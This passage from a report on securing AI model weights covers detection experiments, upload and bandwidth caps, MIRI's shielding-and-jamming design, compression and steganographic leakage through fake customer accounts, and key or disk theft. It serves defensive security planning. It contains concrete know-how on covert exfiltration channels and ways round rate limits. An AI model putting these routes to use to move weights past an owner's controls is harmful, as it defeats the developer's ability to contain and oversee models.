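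The damage could be serious even if no weights are stolen. Thiergart and colleagues list availability (authorised users can still use a system) as a security objective alongside secrecy. A rival or a hostile state may be satisfied with stopping a company's work for a week.

False alarms can also make a theft easier. Staff who find nothing wrong after dozens of alarms may raise the threshold or ignore the next alarm. An attacker could trigger alarms in one part of the building to draw guards away from another.

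An owner can limit this by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. A single sensor might be allowed to pause one server, while erasing many servers would require several kinds of evidence or approval from two people. Any cap on the number of responses should apply only to destructive ones. If it also applied to blocking outgoing transfers, an attacker could use up the cap before starting to copy. Staff should also investigate repeated false alarms as possible sabotage.

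### An experiment on copying

A test on a single server with eight accelerators could show whether sensors can detect someone copying a model's weights. Researchers would run a large model under realistic demand and copy its weights to another machine they control. They would measure current in every supply path, including the slot, and put probes near the PCIe links and network adapters. Separate, trusted traffic counters would record when each copy started and how fast it ran.

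The researchers should copy the weights at full speed and at a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of full speed. They should test each speed while the chips are idle, while they process prompts and while they generate answers. If the sensors detected all of 300 copies made under one set of conditions, the true miss rate would probably be below 1 percent. At a thousandth of full speed, each copy takes 33 minutes, so 300 would take about a week.

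The test should also include transfers that an owner would permit, such as checkpoints, weight updates, model loading and the exchange of intermediate results. The researchers should run some of these twice, once with a log entry and once without. Permission has no physical effect, so if the two runs could be distinguished from sensor data alone, the researchers would have accidentally changed the transfer.

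The researchers would have to fix the alarm threshold before the final test and run that test on different days and chips from those used to set it. A separate team should design copies meant to avoid detection. The server would have to run for 16 days without a false alarm to show that the false-alarm rate is below one per 1,000 chip-hours, which is low enough for the staff alerts in the table. Testing several servers would show whether a threshold set on one works on others.

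The most useful result would be the slowest copying speed that the sensors reliably detect. If that were 100 megabytes a second, a thief who stayed below it would need at least 21 minutes to copy one chip's share of the weights. If the sensors missed even full-speed copies on a busy chip, the owner would have no reason to install them to detect weight theft.

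## Limiting how fast weights could leak out

An owner who can't detect every copy can still try to make copying too slow to be useful. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 proposal from the American AI safety group Redwood Research, relies on weights being so large that a limit on outgoing data could let a company's normal output through and still hold back its model. The SL5 draft's bandwidth cap also relies on the size of the weights. The limit applies to all outgoing data, so nobody has to tell a theft from a permitted transfer.

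The limit has to cover every exit, including covert channels through radio waves, sound and power cables.

### The capacity of a channel

The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which a physical channel can carry data reliably:

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

*C* is the capacity in bits per second. *B* is the bandwidth, the width in hertz of the range of frequencies the sender can use. *S* is the signal power at the receiver, and *N* is the noise power there.

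With a bandwidth of 10,000 hertz and a signal as strong as the noise, a sender can transmit at most 10,000 bits a second. Making the signal 100 times stronger raises the limit only to about 66,600. When the signal is much weaker than the noise, the limit is almost proportional to *S*/*N*, so halving the signal or doubling the noise roughly halves it.

Shielding reduces *S* by weakening the signal on its way out. Jamming increases *N* by transmitting random noise. Sensors also reduce *S*, because a sender who wants to stay hidden has to keep the signal too weak for the sensors to detect.

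Suppose the sensors can detect any transmitter stronger than one microwatt, the shielding weakens signals 10,000 times, and a jammer delivers 100 microwatts of noise to the receiver. Then *S*/*N* is one millionth. Over a bandwidth of one gigahertz, the sender can transmit about 1,440 bits a second.

The table shows how long three secrets would take to leave at different rates, with each weight stored in one byte.

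| Rate | 256-bit key | 70 billion weights | One trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kilobits per second | 0.05 seconds | 3.5 years | 51 years |
| 100 kilobits per second | 0.003 seconds | 65 days | 2.5 years |
| 17 megabits per second | 0.00002 seconds | 9 hours | 5 days |

Researchers have demonstrated both of the higher rates through solid barriers. One group made ordinary memory chips transmit 100 kilobits a second by radio through 15 centimetres of concrete. Another used purpose-built ultrasonic devices to send 17 megabits a second through about 6 centimetres of steel.

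### MIRI's layered design

These examples come from *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a survey published in May 2026 by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation. The survey addresses a problem for verifiers, who may want to inspect all traffic between an operator's accelerators and the outside world. This works only if the operator can't send data around the inspection point.

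MIRI aims to limit hidden traffic to a few kilobits a second for each rack or group of racks, rather than stop every leak. Its four layers of defence are inspections for hidden transmitters, barriers that weaken signals, jamming, and sensors that check for unexpected signals. Guards and cameras protect these defences.

The example design puts a sheet-metal enclosure around eight racks, which hold 576 accelerators. Air, water and cables enter through passages with at least two right-angle bends. Metal sheets separate the racks, and filters block high-frequency signals on the power cables. Cooling water falls through open air in a transparent tank, because an unbroken column of water can carry sound. The verifier's equipment converts light in the network fibres to electrical signals and back, so no light from the operator's hardware leaves the enclosure.

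The sensors can still work during jamming because the verifier generates the noise and can subtract it from what they receive. According to MIRI, ordinary radios have already reduced such noise by a factor of about 8,000. The verifier can also switch the jammer off to take readings, for moments too short for a sender to exploit.

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the racks' assumed price of $32 million. Guards and inspections cost extra. Taking ten racks apart could destroy $40 million of hardware and might still miss a hidden device. If one rack in 100 contained a device, a random sample of ten would include such a rack only about 10 percent of the time.

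The survey is based on three weeks of research, mainly in published literature, and MIRI did not build or test the design. MIRI recommends that anyone who plans to rely on such a system first build a prototype and have people attack it. MIRI is also unsure what the power filters would cost in large quantities.

A prototype would need to test where the jammer should go. MIRI's formula multiplies the benefits of shielding and jamming, which is correct if the noise reaches the receiver at full strength, as it could when one rack is signalling to another. But the design puts the jammer inside the enclosure, so for a receiver outside, the metal weakens the noise as much as the signal. In the earlier example, *S*/*N* would then be one hundredth instead of one millionth, and the limit would rise from 1,440 bits a second to about 14 million, assuming little other noise outside.

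### A thief who accepts being caught

MIRI assumes that the operator is a "covert adversary", who will exploit any gap but must avoid being caught even once. That assumption fits a state that has signed an agreement and wants to appear to comply. But a foreign intelligence agency stealing a company's weights, or an employee who has already arranged to leave the country, may not mind being discovered after getting the weights.

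MIRI suggests keeping the sensitivity of some sensors secret so that an operator has to assume they are sensitive enough to detect theft. Deterrence is much less effective against a thief who needs to succeed only once, because that thief may take the risk.

The capacity limit also rises with the power a sender is willing to use. If the thief in the example transmitted at one watt instead of one microwatt, the signal would be as strong as the noise, and the limit would be one gigabit a second. A terabyte would take 2.2 hours to send. In the five minutes that the SL5 draft allows for guards to respond, the thief could send 37.5 gigabytes, nearly 4 percent of the model. An alarm that cut the power within a second would reduce this to about 125 megabytes.

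Shielding and filters work equally well whether or not the thief fears discovery, so an owner should choose them for the strongest transmitter a thief could plausibly bring in or build. The owner should treat sensors as a way to stop a transmission early.

In other respects the owner's task is easier than the verifier's. MIRI has to assume that an operator with a state's resources has hidden transmitters inside its own servers. A hacker who controls only an owner's software can use only the parts already in the servers and needs a receiver close enough to pick up the signal, so the network cable is a much better way to get the weights out.

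### How much data a service has to send

An owner can cap the rate on a network cable with simple hardware, but the cap has to leave room for legitimate output. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the output rate that a group of 72 accelerators needs to serve DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model. At up to 10,000 tokens a second per chip and two bytes per token, the group needs about 1.4 megabytes a second.

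This is more than 2,000 times the 5 kilobits a second that MIRI would tolerate. A thief who could use the whole allowance would extract the model in about five and a half days, at one byte per weight. With 1,000 such groups, each sending a different part, it would take eight minutes. Expensive shielding does little good if the allowance for authorized output is this high.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also built a prototype with four A100s in two machines to test whether a cap could allow inference but prevent large training runs. They set the limit at one megabyte a second. Text, image and video generation stayed below it, but loading the model exceeded it. An owner concerned only with theft could cap only outgoing traffic, so that the weights could load at full speed. The prototype measured traffic with software on the operator's own machines, and the researchers acknowledge that these measurements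 would be trivial to falsify.

Redwood Research considered total output instead of the rate. It argued that a company's best model might generate about as many tokens over its lifetime as it has parameters, because a company that expected far more use would have spent more on training. For a trillion-parameter model, that is about 4 terabytes of text at four characters per token, or four times the size of the model. If the company could compress this text to less than the size of the model, even a thief with unlimited time could not get all the weights out uncompressed.

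That estimate of use now looks low. At the rates Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume, one group of 72 chips would take 11 days to generate as many tokens as DeepSeek-R1 has parameters. Redwood Research was very unsure of the ratio of tokens generated to parameters, and expected the method to work less well for small, cheap models, which generate far more text relative to their size.

Compression can recover some of the difference. Redwood Research proposed putting a weaker model, one whose theft the company could accept, on both sides of the boundary. The weaker model predicts the stronger one's answer, and only the corrections have to cross. Redwood Research hoped for an average of 0.1 bits per token, which would shrink the 4 terabytes to 12.5 gigabytes.

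*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the compression achieved so far. Asking a model to rewrite its answer briefly, then encoding the result with the help of a language model, reduced text to about 3 percent of its original size. At that ratio, the 4 terabytes would shrink to 120 gigabytes, or about an eighth of a terabyte of weights.

Rinberg and colleagues also tried sending only ten bits per answer. A small model attempted a problem, asked a stronger model ten yes-or-no questions, and revised its answer. This corrected 23 to 72 percent of the small model's mistakes on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones, counting only problems the stronger model could solve. But much of the gain came from the extra thinking. On a set of school mathematics problems, the small model corrected 23 percent of its mistakes when the stronger model answered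 its questions and 19 percent when it answered them itself. The researchers therefore keep ordinary compression as a fallback.

At least one company has introduced bandwidth limits. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, alongside the release of Claude Opus 4. The controls restrict outgoing traffic and can block suspicious flows. Anthropic said it expected rates to become low enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies that they were not yet that low. Setting up the controls also made Anthropic find out how data was leaving its systems.

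### Caps and emission rules in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues require a physical cap on the data leaving each weight enclave. The network around the enclaves has no connection to the outside world, so this data goes to the company's own staff and research systems rather than to millions of customers, which makes a low limit more realistic.

An owner can stay below the cap by keeping data-intensive work inside the enclave. The draft suggests removing a model's reasoning from its answers before sending them out, or sending only an outline of an experiment for less capable models to carry out elsewhere. Anything too large for the cap has to leave on encrypted disks or similar media. According to the draft, this may make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

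The draft's emission rules follow TEMPEST, the US government's standards for protecting equipment against eavesdropping. Besides the shielded walls, they require power conditioning that keeps information off the supply lines. All enclave traffic leaving the area, even if encrypted, has to travel in hardened conduits with alarms. The shielded racks have to meet NSA 94-106, a National Security Agency specification. MIRI reports that some enclosures built to this specification weaken radio signals ten-billionfold between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz. The openings in an AI rack would make that hard to match. The draft's ban on wireless devices also appears to rule out jammers, so the enclave would have to rely mainly on shielding.

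Thiergart and colleagues leave open what the bandwidth limit should be. They also leave open whether racks need the full NSA specification or a reduced one, which TEMPEST category applies, and whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

An owner can get a starting point for the cap by dividing the size of the model by the time a theft should take. A cap of about 25 kilobits a second would make stealing one terabyte take ten years. The owner also has to allow for thieves who compress the weights or use several exits at once.

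### Compressed weights and smaller models

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tests how far a thief could shrink a model. Companies need their compressed models to run quickly, but a thief can accept damage and repair it later with further training. The researchers compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, which they call 16-fold compression, although the figures give about 14-fold. After retraining, the model scored 54.9 percent on a test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5 percent originally.

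The score of a model with 7 billion parameters fell further, from 70.5 to 61.2 percent at 2.26 bits per weight, though the researchers gave it only a twentieth as much retraining. They suggest that larger models may compress to 0.1 bits per weight, because a 70-billion-parameter model's weights changed little when compressed that far. They did not test whether that model still worked well.

The next table gives the time each model would take to leave at 5 kilobits a second.

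| Parameters | 8 bits per weight | 1.15 bits, tested on a small model | 0.1 bits, speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion | 51 years | 7.3 years | 8 months |
| 70 billion | 3.5 years | 6 months | 16 days |
| 7 billion | 4 months | 19 days | 39 hours |

A limit that protects a company's largest model may do little for its smaller ones. The company can try to make weights harder to compress, but when Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, its compressed size grew by only 3 to 10 percent.

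A thief may also want only part of a model. At 5 kilobits a second, a thief would get about 20 gigabytes in a year, or 2 percent of the trillion-parameter model at one byte per weight, which is probably of little use alone. But at the same rate, the 4.2 million weights that a company might add to a public model with LoRA would leak out in less than two hours.

### Many leaks at once

MIRI's target applies to each group of racks, and a large company has many groups. A fleet of 100,000 accelerators fills 174 groups of eight racks. If each group leaked a different part of the trillion-parameter model at 5 kilobits a second, the theft would take about 15 weeks instead of 51 years. At 1.15 bits per weight, it would take 15 days. The owner therefore has to set a limit for the whole facility and divide it among the groups.

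The same problem arises within a group. MIRI calculates that a typical power filter could still let through about 67 kilobits a second if the signal were 100 times as strong as the noise. One group has 64 power cables, so together they could carry about 4.3 megabits a second. MIRI proposes adding noise to each cable, which it expects to reduce the capacity to tens of bits a second.

Ordinary customer traffic offers even more channels. Brown and colleagues considered a thief who controls a company's servers and hides pieces of the weights in answers to 200,000 fake accounts. Their formula is

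time = compressed size of the model / (data per account per day × accounts × share usable for hiding)

One estimate assumes that each account receives 240,000 bits of text per day and that a thief can use a tenth of them to carry weights. Across 200,000 accounts, that comes to 4.8 billion bits a day. Stealing a model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights would then take 6,000 days, or 188 days if the weights were compressed 32-fold. If the company had a 0.1 percent chance of detecting the theft each day, the thief would succeed 0.2 percent of the time without compression and 83 percent of the time with it. If each account also received one image per day, the thief could extract the compressed model in under four days.

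These results depend heavily on the assumed detection rate and on compression that the researchers call extreme. Real users could also carry weights out unknowingly. A reader commenting on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* on the forum LessWrong calculated that hiding 128 bytes in each session would leak a 0.64-terabyte model in 550 months at 10 million sessions a month, or in 5.5 months at a billion.

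Checking the answers can reduce the share of them usable for hiding data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes estimating how likely it is that the claimed model produced each token without tampering, which puts a limit on how much hidden data the answers could contain. If such checks cut the usable share from a tenth to a thousandth, the 188 days would become 51 years. The method does not help if a model reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour.

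### Stolen keys and carried disks

Rate limits offer almost no protection for keys. Making a 256-bit key take a year to leak would require a limit of one bit every 34 hours. MIRI leaves out magnetic channels because they are too slow for its purposes, but researchers have used them to send 40 bits a second through a metal cage, which is fast enough to leak a key in about six seconds.

A thief needs the encrypted file as well as the key, but he could have copied the file months earlier from a badly guarded backup, or intercepted one of the encrypted disks that the SL5 draft prescribes for large transfers. He would then need only the 32-byte key from inside the enclave. Changing the key afterwards would not help, because the old key still opens the old copy.

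The owner therefore has to protect the encrypted copies as well as the keys. Using a different key for each disk limits what one leaked key can decrypt, and destroying old disks leaves fewer copies that a leaked key could decrypt. To protect the keys, the SL5 draft requires each accelerator to have a secure store that the host computer can't read.

A person can also bypass the cap by carrying the weights out. Someone who takes five minutes to carry out a one-terabyte drive moves data at about 27 gigabits a second, more than five million times MIRI's tolerated rate. Redwood Research suggests a building with a single entrance, where staff work in groups and watch each other, guards search everyone who leaves, and equipment never leaves. Failed drives and accelerators would have to stay inside. Searches can miss a small device, particularly one without metal, so the owner still needs seals and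 entry alarms on the servers.

Redwood Research's author, who did not claim to be a security expert, saw about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply and reliably keep weights from leaking out, leaving aside thieves who get past the building's physical security. The author saw a 60 percent chance that the limits would be a useful defence even without strong guarantees.
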